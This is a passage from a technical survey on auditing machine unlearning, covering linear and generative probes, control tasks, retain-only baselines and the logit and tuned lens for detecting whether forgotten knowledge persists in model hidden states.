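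Against this baseline, the evidence of residual knowledge varies widely. It is strongest when 20 Tiny-ImageNet classes are forgotten, where probe accuracy is 24 to 31 points higher for the unlearned models than for the retain-only model. There is no such evidence when one CIFAR-100 class is forgotten, because the retain-only model scores higher than the original and every unlearned model. Random-label's probe accuracy of 79% in that setting is therefore not evidence of residual knowledge.

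Accuracy on the forgotten class alone can also overstate how well a probe works, since a probe that assigns too many images to that class will correctly label more of the images that belong there. On the retain-only CIFAR-10 network, accuracy on the other nine classes fell from 94.7% with the network's own classifier to 90.5% with the probe. An audit should report both the forgotten-class images that the probe misses and the other images that it wrongly assigns to that class.

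Gao and colleagues also tried a simpler probe, which assigns each image to the class with the nearest average feature vector. With one CIFAR-10 class forgotten, it scored 80.3% on the Random-label model and 93.7% on the SalUn model, compared with 47.1% on the retain-only model. These gaps are much wider than the linear probe found. On the single CIFAR-100 class, the simpler probe scored both methods about 15 points above the retain-only model, while the linear probe had scored them below it. A weaker probe has less capacity to learn the class on its own, which may explain the difference. However, the pattern reversed on the 20 Tiny-ImageNet classes, where the simpler probe scored both methods below the retain-only model. Running both probes takes little compute and guards against relying on whichever happens to suit the case.

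### How the features and the classifier come apart

Unlearning can reduce a classifier's accuracy on a class to zero while the class's features survive, because the final layer is no longer aligned with them. Late in training, a classifier's features tend towards neural collapse. All images of a class end up near one average vector, the averages of different classes spread out as evenly as they can, and the final layer's weight vector for each class points along that class's average. Gao and colleagues found that after unlearning, this alignment largely survived for the retained classes, but the forgotten class's weight vector no longer pointed towards its average.

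They also proved that gradient ascent favours this outcome if the features stay fixed in the collapsed arrangement. The forgotten class's weight vector turns to point directly away from that class's average, while the other weight vectors barely move. Suppose three classes have averages of length 1 that lie 120 degrees apart, so the dot product of any two is −0.5. At first, an image of the third class scores 1 for its own class and −0.5 for the others. After unlearning, the third weight vector might be −0.8 times the third average, and each of the other two might be 0.9 times its own average plus 0.1 times the third. The same image now scores −0.8 for its own class and $0.9\times(-0.5)+0.1=-0.35$ for each of the others, so the network never picks the right class. An image of the first class still scores highest for its own class, at 0.85. Because the features have not moved, a new linear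 classifier would recover all three classes.

In one experiment, updating only the final layer during unlearning gave results close to updating the whole network in most cases. When Random-label was used to unlearn one CIFAR-10 class, the final-layer update reduced accuracy on that class to zero and kept 93.4% accuracy on the other classes, slightly more than the full update. Updating only the final layer leaves the network's features unchanged, so a probe trained on them must score the same as before unlearning.

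To prevent this, Gao and colleagues propose fixing each final weight vector to its class's average, so that training has to change the features. Unlearning then becomes much harder. Random-label left 80.7% accuracy on the forgotten CIFAR-10 class. UNSIR reduced accuracy to 12.9% for the network itself and 31.2% for a linear probe. Gao and colleagues count a score below the retain-only model's 77.4% as an improvement. For an auditor the result is ambiguous, because a network whose features are worse at recognising aeroplanes than those of a network never trained on them has lost some general visual ability along with what it learned from the aeroplane images.

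### Letting the probe write the answer

A probe with a fixed set of labels can't read out a name or a date that is not among them. Reisizadeh and colleagues therefore trained generative probes, which write answers token by token. For each layer $\ell$, they copied the model's own unembedding and trained the copy, $W^{(\ell)}$, to predict forget-set answers from that layer's hidden states:

$$\min_{W^{(\ell)}}\ \mathbb{E}_{(q,a)}\Bigl[-\sum_t\log P_{W^{(\ell)}}\bigl(a_t\mid R^{(\ell)}(q,a_{<t})\bigr)\Bigr].$$

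Here $q$ is a question, $a_t$ is the $t$-th token of the answer, and $R^{(\ell)}(q,a_{<t})$ is the frozen model's hidden state at layer $\ell$ after it has processed the question and the answer tokens before $a_t$. The loss covers answer tokens only. At test time the decoder picks a token, the frozen model processes it up to layer $\ell$, and the decoder reads the next hidden state. The part that Reisizadeh and colleagues train is a linear map, as in an ordinary linear probe, but it has one output for every token in the vocabulary and can read several hidden states in a row.

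The probes were trained on 80% of the forget questions and tested on the other 20%. Training ran for up to 50 passes through the data and stopped early after three passes without improvement.

| Benchmark | Model | Unlearning methods | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU, 20 authors | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | NPO, SimNPO, RMU | Share of answers that entail the right one, according to a separate language model |
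| MUSE-News, articles | Llama-2-7B | GradDiff, NPO, SimNPO, SURE, SAM | Overlap with the real continuation |
| MUSE-News, questions | Llama-2-7B | the same five | Share of the right answer's keywords that appear |
| WMDP-Bio, rewritten as open questions | Zephyr-7B | GradDiff, NPO, SimNPO, RMU | A language model's grade from 1 to 4 |

SAM is NPO with an addition meant to make relearning harder. SURE comes from work on unlearned knowledge that returns when quantization compresses a model's weights to fewer bits.

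For nearly all the methods on TOFU, the unlearned model leaked more from its hidden states than from its outputs. On MUSE-News, decoders at several layers recovered a significant amount of article text that the models no longer produced. The decoders also got more of the question keywords right than the models did, but only in the final layers. For example, one question was what year Paul O'Grady hosted the stag party for Elton John and David Furnish, according to John. The correct answer is 2005. The models unlearned with NPO, SAM and SimNPO answered 2004, 2001 and 2000, but a decoder at layer 28 produced 2005 for all three.

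On WMDP-Bio, RMU looked best in the multiple-choice test, with an accuracy of 31.2% against 41.6% for SimNPO and 42.5% for NPO, but it was substantially more vulnerable than either under generative probing. The GradDiff, NPO and SimNPO models' own answers scored near the bottom of the scale, but decoders recovered substantial content from these models too.

RMU's leakage is less surprising because RMU leaves the model's early layers unchanged. Any information a decoder could read from those layers before unlearning is still there.

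### What a multiple-choice probe can miss

Reisizadeh and colleagues attribute the disagreement over RMU to differences in what the tests require. To make a model fail a multiple-choice test, unlearning only has to disrupt the ranking of a few options at one token position, which can leave the content of the answer intact.

For example, suppose a question about an author's genre offers Historical Fiction and Romance. Let $c$ be +1 if the author writes historical fiction and −1 if the author writes romance. Let $o$ be +1 if the prompt lists Historical Fiction as option A and −1 if it lists it as option B. The correct letter is A when $c$ and $o$ have the same sign, and B when they differ. Now suppose the hidden state holds $c$ and $o$ as two separate numbers. A linear probe for the genre can read $c$ and always be right, but if the four combinations are equally common, the best logistic regression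 for the letter gives both numbers a weight of zero and always puts the probability of A at 50%. A linear probe can read the letter only if the model has already matched the fact to the options, and unlearning could break that step without removing the fact.

The generative decoder also has the advantage of starting from a copy of the unembedding, which already has a direction for every word. Training mainly has to correct for the difference between the chosen layer and the last one, and a correction learned from some answers can help the decoder read others. A four-way probe is trained from scratch, and the letters it learns to predict have no meaning outside each question.

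Reisizadeh and colleagues call their probe strictly stronger than a classification probe. It is stronger at recovering content, but the two probes measure different things. A model may represent which of four options is correct without holding enough information to write the answer unaided, much as people can recognise names they couldn't recall. The WMDP comparison also changes several things at once, including the question format, scoring and probe size, so it doesn't isolate the reason for the higher leakage.

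### When the probe may be supplying the answer

The most obvious worry is the decoder's size. A four-way linear probe on Zephyr-7B has about 16,000 parameters. A copy of the unembedding has 131 million, and Reisizadeh and colleagues fitted it to about 80 examples for the MUSE questions. With that many parameters, some of the decoder's output may come from its own training rather than from what the model retains of the forget set.

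Any leakage from training to test questions on TOFU would likely come from overlap between facts about the same author, such as book titles that fit the author's genre. Reisizadeh and colleagues do not report grouping questions by author when splitting the data, and a random split would put about 16 questions on each author in the training set and four in the test set.

General knowledge can also lead to a correct answer, as in the stag party example. Elton John and David Furnish entered a civil partnership in December 2005, which news media covered around the world. A model that had never seen the BBC article could still associate the couple with that year, and a decoder trained to answer in a few keywords might well output it. MUSE's retain-only model scores 33.1 on the forget-set questions without a probe.

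To test for both routes, the same decoder can be trained on the same questions using the hidden states of a retain-only model. Reisizadeh and colleagues did not do this in their main experiments or appendices. They compared unlearned models with the original model and with one trained to resist such decoders. The resistant model leaked less, which suggests the decoder can't produce everything by itself, but the resistance training may also have damaged features that any model would have. Their results are good evidence that a trained decoder can extract more than the model's outputs reveal. How much of the extracted material is residual knowledge remains unmeasured, and Gao and colleagues' results with retain-only networks suggest that the baseline can be high.

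The test sets are also small. Testing on 20% of the 100 news questions leaves only 20 yes-or-no items, and a score of 50% on 20 items has a 95% interval of about ±22 points. The TOFU test set has 80 questions, but the differences of interest there are small. The original model's answers score 26.7 and SimNPO's score 15.6, a gap equivalent to about nine of the 80 questions.

The automatic scorer that grades the decoders on TOFU adds its own uncertainty. It also graded the 64-sample test on TOFU, where the RMU model scored 96.7, above the original model's 84.3. Unlearning can't have added facts about the authors, so some of those hits must come from more varied guessing or lenient scoring.

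The question is easiest to settle on TOFU, where training a retain-only model takes little compute. An auditor could train identical decoders on the unlearned and retain-only models, using 16 of the 20 forgotten authors for training and the other four for testing, and rotate the split until every author has been tested. Rotation would give 400 test answers per model instead of 80, and no decoder would be tested on an author it had trained on.

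## Controls and baselines for a probe's score

A probe that gets 78% of held-out items right may be detecting knowledge of the forget set that remains in the model. Its score may also come from unbalanced labels, names the probe memorised during its own training, clues in the wording, or general knowledge that any competent model has. Accuracy alone can't separate these explanations, so an auditor runs the same kind of probe again under conditions that each isolate one of them.

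| Control | False conclusion it blocks |
|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | The score beats 50%, so the hidden states must carry the property |
| Control task | The hidden states carry the property, when the probe has memorised it name by name |
| Untrained network | Training put the information there |
| Text-only classifier | The model worked the property out, when the wording gives it away |
| Original model | A low score means removal, when the probe never worked |
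| Retain-only model | A high score means residual knowledge, when a model without the forget set scores the same |

### Shuffled labels

The simplest control shuffles the training labels and leaves the hidden states and test labels unchanged, as *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) does. If 70% of the statements are true, a probe trained on shuffled labels can still score 70% by labeling every statement true. With balanced labels, it should do no better than chance. In *Knowing Before Answering* (2026), probes on 13 models scored between 69% and 91% on a three-way task when trained on the real labels, and averaged 33.2% when trained on shuffled ones.

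Repeating the shuffle many times gives the distribution of scores expected when there is nothing to find. If 19 of 1,000 shuffles match or beat the real score, the p-value is $(1+19)/(1+1000)$, or about 0.02. Each repetition has to refit the probe and redo everything else the auditor did with the real labels, such as choosing the best layer. Braun simulated audits with nothing to find and tested them at the 5% level. Resampling the test items around a fixed probe gave false positives in up to 9% of these audits, while shuffling and refitting kept the rate near 2%. Refitting can be fast with ridge regression, because the predictions are a fixed matrix times the labels. This let Braun run 2,000 shuffles in 2.4 seconds instead of a projected 1.9 hours.

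Shuffling the labels is a weak test because it destroys every link between labels and text at once. A probe that relies entirely on wording still passes. Shuffling also doesn't expose facts that appear in both halves of the split, because it breaks that leak too.

### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, kept the labels random but made them consistent. Their real task was to tag each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech, using hidden states from ELMo, a 2018 language model. For the control task they drew a random tag for each word in the vocabulary and used it wherever that word appeared. ELMo can't have learned these arbitrary tags, but a probe that recognises the word can memorise its tag and get it right in new sentences. They define

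$$\text{selectivity}=\text{accuracy on the real task}-\text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, for a selectivity of 26.0. A small neural network with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The network's higher control score shows that it can memorise much more than the linear probe, even though the two did about equally well on the real task. Cutting its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points. Dropout, the usual way to restrain such probes, didn't reliably raise selectivity.

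The right control task depends on the shortcut the auditor suspects. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) controls for position, because a probe could score well by detecting how far along a chain of reasoning a hidden state came from. One control gives all states at a position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, so each position keeps its true success rate.

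On TOFU, a probe may score well by recognizing the author's name. To test for this, an auditor probing for genre could assign each author a random genre and use it for all 20 of that author's questions. If the questions are split randomly into training and test sets, the probe can learn to map names to genres and do well on this control. If no author appears in both sets, control accuracy should fall to chance. The control therefore measures the leakage that splitting by author prevents.

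The same idea suits the generative decoders of Reisizadeh and colleagues, which had far more parameters than training answers. An auditor could give each author another author's full set of answers, train the decoder on 80% of the reassigned answers and test it on the rest. Any success above chance would come from relations it learned between answers during training.

The interpretability survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) recommends reporting a control task with every probing result, preferring the simplest probe that works, and repeating the analysis over several seeds and data splits.

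### Control accuracy depends on the representation too

Selectivity is based on the assumption that only the probe can be responsible for success on a control task. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) checked this on GPT-2 in *Probing via Prompting*. They compared two ordinary probes with a prompting method, which learns a sequence of vectors to place before the text so that GPT-2 itself predicts the label. They then repeated the comparison on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights.

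| Probe | Trained GPT-2, real task | Trained, control task | Selectivity | Untrained GPT-2, real task | Untrained, control task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 89.6 | 48.8 | 40.8 | 38.8 | 35.8 |
| Neural network | 94.0 | 69.6 | 24.4 | 47.9 | 45.7 |
| Prompting | 94.3 | 74.5 | 19.8 | 13.1 | 7.7 |

Prompting is the worst of the three methods by selectivity but the best by comparison with an untrained network, where it barely beats the 12.6% accuracy that comes from always choosing the most common tag. More importantly, control accuracy fell for every method when the weights were random, although the control labels and the probes were the same. A probe can memorise a tag for each word only if the hidden state makes the word easy to recognise, and training makes words easier to recognise.

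This matters for unlearning because the method may damage how a model represents names. Suppose a probe scores 80% on the original model with a control accuracy of 70%, and 75% on the unlearned model with a control accuracy of 60%. Selectivity rises from 10 to 15 points because control accuracy fell more than probe accuracy, not because unlearning added knowledge. Hewitt and Liang's comparison of ELMo's layers has the same ambiguity. The first layer was slightly more accurate than the second, but the second was more selective by 5.4 points, perhaps because word identity was harder to read there. Selectivity is a good guide for choosing between probes on one model, but comparisons between models need to report both accuracies, since a change in selectivity alone isn't evidence about the forget set.

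### Untrained networks and text-only classifiers

The linear probe scores 38.8% on an untrained GPT-2, three times the score from always guessing the most common tag. The network's random layers scramble the input but preserve information about which words it contains, and the probe learns from its labels how to match that information to tags. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) adds a stricter control that replaces the hidden states with random numbers unrelated to the text. A high score on this control means there is a fault in the data handling. If the probe fails on random numbers but succeeds on an untrained network, it is using information about the words.

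Beating an untrained network is a weak test for a probe. *Beyond Tokens in Language Models* (2025) uses a randomly initialised Mistral-7B as the baseline for a text-genre probe, and treats a higher score on the trained model as evidence that the probe doesn't rely on spurious correlations. But training also makes spurious clues, such as a topic that happens to accompany the label, easier to read. The baseline also can't show whether the higher score comes from the forget set or from something else the model learned.

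A text-only classifier measures how well the wording alone predicts the labels. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing* (2026) sorts questions into six levels of thinking. A classifier that used only word frequencies reached 73%, compared with 16.7% for guessing. A probe score of 75% on those questions would therefore provide almost no evidence about the model.

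This control is only useful if the classifier is good. Braun simulated audits with nothing to find, subtracting a control classifier's accuracy from the probe's accuracy at its best layer. The test raised a false alarm 3% of the time when the control had 96 features and 99% of the time when it had 1,200. The larger classifier had too few examples for its size, so its accuracy was 57%, compared with 65% for the smaller one, which made the probe appear to have an advantage. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) partly guards against this by using the best of four baselines. Three are classifiers trained on single words, word pairs and short character sequences, using the same data splits as the probe, and the fourth uses text length alone.

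Baselines also have sampling error. Braun tested a model that other researchers had deliberately contaminated and at first got a p-value of 0.0075. That calculation treated the baseline as exact. Estimating the baseline again with different random splits showed that it varied more than the null distribution did, and allowing for this raised the p-value to 0.0745.

### Testing on a memorised passage the probe has never seen

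Controls are especially difficult for verbatim wording because any comparison text necessarily contains different words from the forgotten passage. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, Rupa and Andy (2026) found that a probe trained to separate one memorised passage from one paraphrase scored 100% on every model they tried, using only the difference in wording. Their leave-one-out protocol instead tests whether a probe trained on several memorised passages recognises another one.

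1. Collect passages that the model assigns high probability, such as the opening of the MIT software licence.
2. Write two paraphrases of each in the same style, and check that the model has memorised neither.
3. Place 24 neutral openings before every text, to get varied hidden states at the last token.
4. Set one passage aside. At each depth, train a logistic regression to separate the other passages from their first paraphrases.
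5. Test it on the 24 versions of the held-out passage and the 24 versions of its paraphrase. Repeat until every passage has had a turn, and average.
6. Run steps 4 and 5 again with the first paraphrases in place of the memorised passages and the second paraphrases in place of the first.

The last step gives the paraphrase null. Neither set of texts is memorised, so any success comes from ordinary differences in wording. The gap at depth $d$ is

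$$g_d=\text{accuracy}_{\text{memorised vs paraphrase}}(d)-\text{accuracy}_{\text{paraphrase vs paraphrase}}(d).$$

| Model | Passages | Mean gap over layers | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 8 | +0.347 | +0.537 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 7 | +0.191 | +0.449 |
| Mistral-7B | 5 | +0.297 | +0.471 |

With shuffled labels the probe stays near 0.5, but in the middle layers the paraphrase null reaches roughly 0.7 on GPT-2 Medium and 0.8 on Mistral-7B. Someone who compared the probe with shuffled labels alone would count that excess over chance as memorisation. On Pythia-70M the null stays close to 0.5. At the last depth it is 0.455, and subtracting it from the real score of 0.992 gives the largest gap, 0.537. Of that gap, 0.045 is there only because the null happened to fall below chance.

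On a pool of seven passages, an untrained Pythia-70M had a mean gap of +0.188, compared with +0.323 for the trained model, so more than half of the average gap appears without training. The untrained model's gap peaks at +0.327 in the first layer and ends at −0.042 in the last, while the trained model's gap reaches +0.643 at depth four and is still +0.241 in the last layer. Rupa and Andy therefore base their claims on the deep layers.

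The wording of the MIT licence texts may explain the untrained network's gap. The original begins "Permission is hereby granted", while one paraphrase begins by explicitly denying permission and the other by withholding authorisation. A probe could learn from the other licences to separate granting from refusing, and the paraphrase null wouldn't subtract this because it compares one refusal with another. When Rupa and Andy matched the vocabulary of memorised and control texts, held-out accuracy was between 0.59 and 0.73, well below the scores in the main experiment.

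They also ran the protocol on 30 documents from the Pile, Pythia's public training corpus. Pythia-70M reproduced 98% of the tokens in these documents and 35% in the controls, and the gap peaked at +0.413. Using these documents avoids the problem of hand-written paraphrases. It doesn't fully isolate memorisation, though, since the model may reproduce text that is simply repetitive and easy to predict. The controls also come from the Pile, so the probe separates documents the model can recite from ones it can't, rather than training documents from unseen ones.

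### What the leave-one-out score shows after unlearning

Rupa and Andy then made Pythia-70M unlearn the memorised passages and trained new probes. At the last depth, accuracy was 0.929 for the original model and also after gradient ascent, NPO and refusal tuning. After RMU it was 0.857. These values correspond to only 13 and 12 correct answers out of 14. When they shuffled the labels and took the best score over five depths, 5% of the shuffles reached 0.929 or more. They count a probe that gets everything wrong as fully informative, which matters for models trained against a probe but also raises the scores from shuffled labels. The 5% threshold for a single depth must be somewhat lower, but the scores are still weak evidence by themselves.

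Gradient ascent also badly damaged the model, raising its perplexity on other text from 191 to 10,199 (lower is better). The probe's score did not change, which could mean that the trace of memorisation is very durable, or that the probe is using features of the text that even a broken model passes on. The untrained network's gap had vanished by the last depth, which is evidence against the simplest version of the second explanation.

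Rupa and Andy trained a tiny transformer to memorise nine secrets, then made it imitate a teacher that had never memorised them. This almost eliminated the student's recall of the secrets. A leave-one-out probe scored 0.922 on the student, while the best score at any depth of the teacher was 0.661. The teacher is a proper reference because it serves as a retain-only model, and its score is well above 0.5.

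The new probe can still give a misleading result when it trains on other unlearned passages. If unlearning leaves the same mark on all of them, the probe can learn that mark and detect it in the held-out passage, even if none of that passage's content survives.

### Training only on what the model was allowed to keep

Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, avoid this problem by keeping everything forgotten out of the probe's training data. They built sequences from an artificial grammar with 24 symbols at each level. Each symbol can be spelled as any of several pairs of symbols from the level below. For example, A might be written as "b c" or "d e". They first taught a transformer the whole grammar, then fine-tuned it on sequences that used only half of the spellings, say "b c" but never "d e".

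The probe takes the hidden state at the end of a spelling and predicts which symbol the spelling stands for. Luo and colleagues trained it on 4,096 sequences that used only the kept spellings, then tested it on 4,096 others in which a deleted spelling replaced the kept one at the position of interest. The probe was trained on "b c" with the label A, but never on "d e" in that position. It can predict A for "d e" only if the transformer still gives "d e" a hidden state similar to that of "b c".

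Before fine-tuning, about half of the spellings the transformer generated were ones that Luo and colleagues would later delete. Fine-tuning quickly reduced that share to almost zero at all four levels of the grammar, but the probe's accuracy stayed close to 100% and dropped only after orders of magnitude more training steps. Dividing the learning rate by three made the outputs take about three times as long to change and the hidden states about nine times as long. Luo and colleagues attribute the change in the hidden states to random drift in the weights, because weak pressure back towards the original weights delayed it and stronger pressure prevented it.

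In a retraining test with one seed, the transformer relearned the spellings at the upper three levels faster than a new network learned them, if retraining started while the probe still worked. Most of that advantage was gone once the probe had failed. This supports the view that the probe was measuring something the transformer could use.

Luo and colleagues fine-tuned on narrower data, without a loss designed to remove the deleted spellings. NPO or RMU may alter the hidden states sooner, so the long delay may not carry over to unlearning, but the experimental design does. On TOFU, an auditor could train a genre probe only on retained authors and test it on the forgotten ones. If the probe succeeded, its labels or a mark left by unlearning would be unlikely explanations, although the genres might be easy to guess. If it failed, the result would be ambiguous, because unlearning may have moved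 the forgotten authors' hidden states to a region the probe never trained on, as RMU does by design. The auditor should then also try a probe trained on some of the forgotten authors.

### Ceiling, floor and a worked audit

With the original model's score as a ceiling and the retain-only model's score as a floor, an auditor can estimate how much of the knowledge remains:

$$\text{share remaining}=\frac{A_{\text{unlearned}}-A_{\text{retain-only}}}{A_{\text{original}}-A_{\text{retain-only}}},$$

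where $A$ is the accuracy of a probe trained afresh on that model.

In an invented audit, a probe judges statements about forgotten authors, half of them true. It scores 78% on the unlearned model, 84% on the original and 71% on the retain-only model. With shuffled labels it scores 52%. The unlearned model therefore retains $(78-71)/(84-71)=7/13$, or 54%, of the original's lead over the retain-only model. The shuffled score isn't used in this calculation and only confirms that the labels are balanced and the fitting procedure isn't inflating the probe's score.

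The 54% is an average over facts, and unlearning may have affected some more than others. Suppose the probe reads some facts perfectly and gets 71% of the others right, the same accuracy it has on the retain-only model. Then it reads $13/29$, or 45%, of the facts in the original model and $7/29$, or 24%, in the unlearned one, so unlearning has removed a little under half of the readable facts.

The estimate is also less precise than it looks, because it divides one small difference by another. The 95% interval runs from about 30% to 78% with 1,000 independent statements for each model, and from about 16% to 92% with 400. Using the same statements for all three models usually narrows the interval.

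Without the retain-only model, an auditor might take the shuffled score as the floor. The share remaining becomes $(78-52)/(84-52)=26/32$, or 81%, and the verdict changes from "about half is left" to "unlearning barely worked". By the same calculation, the retain-only model itself would seem to hold 59% of knowledge it never had. The answer depends heavily on the missing number:

| Retain-only score | Share remaining |
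|---|---|
| 52% | 81% |
| 60% | 75% |
| 71% | 54% |
| 76% | 25% |
| 78% | 0% |

This varies across the image classifiers of Gao and colleagues. For networks unlearned with random labels, their linear-probe scores give a share of 91% for one CIFAR-10 class and 77% for 20 Tiny-ImageNet classes. The formula is meaningless for the single CIFAR-100 class because the retain-only network outscored the original.

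A single retain-only model is also only one sample, because different random seeds produce different networks from the same data. Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, therefore trained ten retain-only image classifiers and held out another to check the method. They compare hidden states by similarity rather than with a probe, and report a difference only if the unlearned model falls outside the range of the retain-only models in at least 95% of resamplings. Between 5% and 95%, they call the result inconclusive. Probe scores should also be compared with those of several retain-only models. If three such models in the invented audit scored 68%, 71% and 76%, the corresponding estimates would run from 63% down to 25%.

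### What can stand in for the retain-only model

**An earlier model** can serve as a baseline if the model learned the forget set through fine-tuning. Llama-2-7B came out in July 2023, so before any fine-tuning it can't have learned the later BBC articles in MUSE. It hasn't learned the retain set either, which may lower the probe's score for reasons unrelated to the forget set. The auditor can check this by probing the earlier and unlearned models on facts that neither has seen.

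**Matched facts that the model has never seen** need no second model. For TOFU, an auditor could generate new fictional authors with the same instructions, train a probe on statements about some of them and test it on the others. Because the unlearned model knows nothing about these people, the score shows how well a probe can do from names, wording and general knowledge alone. The new facts have to be as easy to guess as the old ones. Braun describes a similar case in mathematics, where other researchers commissioned GSM1k to match the GSM8K test in the number of steps, the size of the answers and how often people solve the problems. A text-only classifier can check the match. Braun's scored between 49% and 52% on two well-matched pairs of Pile samples, and 86% on a set of Wikipedia texts divided by date. This approach doesn't suit WMDP, because nobody can write real biology questions in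 the same field and be sure that the model has never seen the answers.

**A model trained on filtered data** is the closest baseline for that kind of knowledge. Barez and colleagues describe work by O'Brien and colleagues, who trained three 6.9-billion-parameter models on differently filtered data and showed that filtering can remove knowledge used as a proxy for biological hazards. Such a model is about the size of Zephyr-7B but has a different training history, so its probe score is only a rough floor. Comparing it with a less strictly filtered model from the same series would show how much of the score depends on the removed text.

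If none of these is available, a text-only classifier can still put an upper bound on the estimate. A probe on a retain-only model should normally score at least as high as this classifier, because the model's hidden states contain both the words and general knowledge. If the classifier scored 64% in the invented audit, the share remaining would be at most $(78-64)/(84-64)$, or 70%, and could still be zero.

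## Reading intermediate layers through the model's own vocabulary

A probe needs so many controls largely because it is trained on labelled examples. The logit lens, which requires no training, skips the remaining layers and applies the model's own unembedding directly to a hidden state from the middle of the network to see which words score highest. A pseudonymous researcher, nostalgebraist, introduced it in 2020 for GPT-2.

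### One fact, layer by layer

Let $h_\ell$ be the hidden state after layer $\ell$ at the last token of a prompt. The logit lens computes

$$p_\ell=\operatorname{softmax}\bigl(W\,\mathrm{Norm}(h_\ell)\bigr),$$

where $W$ is the unembedding and $\mathrm{Norm}$ is the rescaling that the model applies just before it. At the last layer, $p_\ell$ is the model's actual output. At an earlier layer, it is the output the model would give if every later layer added nothing to the residual stream.

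For example, a hypothetical model has four layers, no normalisation, and a vocabulary of "Lisbon", "Oslo", "in" and "a". The prompt is "Ana Duarte was born in", and unlearning is meant to remove the answer, "Lisbon". After layer 3, the lens gives the four tokens scores of 4, 1, 1 and 0, so the probability of "Lisbon" is $e^4/(e^4+2e+1)=0.89$. Unlearning has changed only layer 4, which now lowers the score of "Lisbon" by 5, raises "Oslo" by 2 and lowers "in" by 1. The final scores are −1, 3, 0 and 0, so the model answers "Oslo". The table gives the rank and probability of "Lisbon".

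| After layer | Original | Unlearned | Retain-only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4th, 0.08 | 4th, 0.08 | 4th, 0.08 |
| 2 | 2nd, 0.28 | 2nd, 0.28 | 2nd, 0.21 |
| 3 | 1st, 0.89 | 1st, 0.89 | 1st, 0.53 |
| 4 (output) | 1st, 0.97 | 4th, 0.02 | 1st, 0.61 |

The unlearned model doesn't output the answer, Lisbon, but the lens still recovers it after layer 3. The retain-only model was not trained on this author, yet it also ranks Lisbon highly because the name sounds Portuguese, so rank alone can't distinguish the two models at layer 3. The evidence of residual knowledge is the gap between 0.89 for the unlearned model and 0.53 for the retain-only model, and an auditor would want to see such a gap across many authors.

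### The tuned lens

Later layers usually add something, even on average. If they lower the score of "in" on every prompt, the plain lens will always overrate it. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) measured this bias by comparing the lens's average prediction over a large sample of text with the model's average output. In GPT-Neo-2.7B the two differed by 4 to 5 bits at most of its layers. For comparison, the average outputs of a small and a large model from the Pythia family differed by 0.0068 bits.

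The plain lens also failed outright on some models. On one GPT-Neo example, it produced nothing interpretable before layer 21. In more than half of the layers of BLOOM and OPT-125M, its top word was often the latest input token.

Part of the trouble is that different layers represent the same information along different directions. The tuned lens adds a learned correction for each layer:

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell)=\mathrm{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell+b_\ell).$$

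The vector $b_\ell$ compensates for the average update that the plain lens leaves out, and the matrix $A_\ell$ translates the layer's directions into those of the last layer. Belrose and colleagues freeze the model and train $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ to minimise the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's final output and the lens's prediction. They start from the plain lens and train on ordinary text for 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each.

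For Llama-2-7B, the tuned lens's correction would have about 17 million parameters per layer, compared with 131 million for the generative probes of Reisizadeh and colleagues. The training target matters more than the size. The tuned lens learns to match the model's final predictions and is never given the correct answers.

This target is a drawback in an unlearning audit because the unlearned model's outputs no longer show the forgotten answers, so a tuned lens fitted to text about the forgotten authors could learn to suppress those answers too. An auditor can instead fit the lens on general text, or fit it on the original model and copy the correction to the unlearned one. Belrose and colleagues copied a lens from LLaMA 13B to Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from it. On conversations, the copied lens did about as well as one trained on Vicuna, and on general text it was at most 0.3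 bits per byte worse. RMU displaces the model's forget-set states, so a copied lens may fail on them whether or not the facts remain.

### Why a hit says more than a miss

Suppose a linear probe and the logit lens both decode "Lisbon" from layer 20. The probe may have learned from its training labels that certain names go with Lisbon, but the lens uses no training labels. The lens also measures activity along the direction that raises the Lisbon score at the output, whereas a probe can use any direction, including one that has no effect on later layers.

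Belrose and colleagues tested whether the tuned lens depends on the same directions as the model. They erased directions one at a time from the hidden states of Pythia-410M at layer 18. The directions that most affected the lens's output also tended to most affect the model's output, with a rank correlation of 0.89. They used ordinary text, so the result may not hold for a fact that unlearning has suppressed. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026), which uses the plain lens, likewise treats a high score as evidence that the hidden state lines up with the model's readout, but not that later layers use the information.

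A miss is much weaker evidence, because it shows only that the word doesn't rank highly when this matrix is applied to this layer. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) points out that information the model uses later may never appear as a top-ranked token.

The lens also cannot detect the insensitive directions in the theorem of Reisizadeh and colleagues, because it uses the same unembedding, which is insensitive to them. In the two-city toy model with an exactly insensitive direction, the lens would give the same reading for every author. It works well for finding an answer that a later layer cancels, but poorly for one that the unembedding cannot express. Activation patching can also reveal an answer in hidden states where the lens indicates that it has been erased.

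### Deleted facts among the top candidates

In *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?*, Patil, Hase and Bansal (2023) ran the first prominent test on deleted knowledge. They deleted facts that GPT-J had known, one at a time, using ROME and MEMIT, which change single facts by rewriting weights in one layer or several. They tested only facts with single-token answers. They then collected the lens's top tokens from several layers and counted the deleted answer as recovered if it was among 20 candidates.

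The table gives success rates, in percent, on two sets of facts. "Dummy" means the edit trained the model to output that word instead of the answer.

| Edit | CounterFact | zsRE |
|---|---|---|
| ROME, "dummy" | 36.8 | 36.8 |
| ROME, lower the answer's probability | 22.2 | 41.4 |
| ROME, teach a false answer | 99.2 | 20.7 |
| MEMIT, "dummy" | 67.1 | 88.6 |
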